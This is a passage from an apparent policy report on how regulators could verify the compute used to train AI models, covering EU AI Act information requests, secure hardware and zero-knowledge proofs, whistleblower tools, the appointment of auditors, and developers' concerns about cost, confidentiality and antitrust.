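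The UN board says some recent chips can already support the secure-hardware option, although probably not securely against every government. Both sides inspect a program, the developer supplies its private data, and the hardware releases only the result. For the example run, the program could read the job log and the cloud bill and report whether the total exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The program couldn't detect a job the developer had deleted from the data beforehand, so the cloud provider would have to sign the bill and send it separately. Zero-knowledge proofs would also miss an entire cluster if it were left out of the proof.

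Combined filings work better for tracking a company's total capacity than for applying a threshold to one model. If the example developer reported only that its run used between 5×10^24 and 2×10^25 FLOP, it would protect its token count but leave unclear whether the run crossed the legal threshold.

### Evidence held abroad

The AI Act covers foreign companies that supply the EU market (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A developer in San Francisco with chips in Texas therefore has to answer an Article 91 request, and the Commission can threaten its access to European customers if it refuses.

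A cloud company in Texas doesn't have to answer a request for information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, because the article covers only the provider of the model. The Commission would have to get the cloud company's statement through the developer. Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. Such an arrangement with the United States could give it access to export filings or ownership records, if American law allowed their release.

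The UN board warns that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction to avoid checks that depend on tracking hardware. It describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run. Compute providers would confirm the notice, under the law of the country where they operate, before supplying the chips. Someone other than the developer would hold a list of declared runs. Companies that train on their own chips would still need a separate check, and every country with large data centers would have to take part.

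### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal something missing from an auditor's records, such as a second cluster. Large runs need people to manage the scheduler, storage and payments, so several employees would probably know about an unreported run. If an employee sent the AI Office the log entry for the example developer's reinforcement learning stage, the Office could request that job's records and its starting checkpoint by name, though the tip wouldn't prove the compute total.

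The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports, with documents, from people professionally connected to a provider. They can also answer follow-up questions anonymously, which matters because a tip about compute will often need a technical explanation. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lists the deadlines as seven working days for confirmation and three months for feedback, or six in exceptional cases. Legal protection against retaliation has covered reports of AI Act violations only since 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*.

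California's SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections apply only to "covered employees", broadly those whose jobs involve managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who runs the cluster may know much more about hidden compute but would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

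### Who appoints and pays the auditor

In an EU evaluation, the Commission chooses the experts from its scientific panel, from a standing list or through a public tender. Under the implementing regulation, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Providers can object to an expert but can't pick one. Like the central assignment of auditors in the Gujarat experiment, this avoids the conflict of interest that arises when companies choose their own auditors. However, checking the past year's contracts will be awkward in a field where most people who can measure utilization have worked for a developer.

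In New York, large developers will pay a proportional charge toward the state's cost of administering their disclosures, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A regulator could fund compute audits the same way, so that no developer pays its own auditor. California asks large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but lets them choose the assessors.

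### What developers can fairly object to

Compute audits would cost the most, relative to the size of the run, for developers near a threshold. These developers are usually much smaller than the leading companies, and re-running even one segment of training would add about 1% to the cost of the example run, before any auditor's fees. A developer just under the threshold can avoid the audit by accepting classification as above it, but must then meet the duties that come with that classification.

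The worry about leaks is partly justified. Every extra copy of a log or a set of weights is another target for thieves, and the Commission's duty to delete data helps only after the Commission has finished using the data. Developers' right to defend themselves creates a less obvious risk. If the Commission suspects a developer because its utilization is unusually low compared with its rivals', the developer can have named outside lawyers and experts examine the Commission's file, which may contain the rivals' figures. The implementing regulation forbids these advisers from passing on what they read and requires them to report any job they take with the developer or a competitor until three years after the investigation ends. The Commission can also withhold a document if disclosure would do too much harm. The safest approach is still to put less in the file, for example by having an auditor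 confirm that a rival's utilization was above 40% without recording the exact figure.

Sharing compute data can also raise antitrust problems, because competitors that know one another's capacity and plans can coordinate more easily. Sending a figure to a regulator in confidence isn't an exchange between competitors, and an audit firm that serves several developers can use separate teams. The concern is stronger for public reports. Until 2023, American antitrust agencies had a safe harbor for health care providers that shared price and cost data through a third party. The data had to be more than three months old, and each published statistic had to combine at least five providers, none of which contributed more than 25%. An industry-wide compute total could easily fail the last condition, because a few companies use so much of the world's AI compute. The company reports proposed by Dean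 and Larsen might appear every two weeks, so their data would also be much fresher than the safe harbor allowed.
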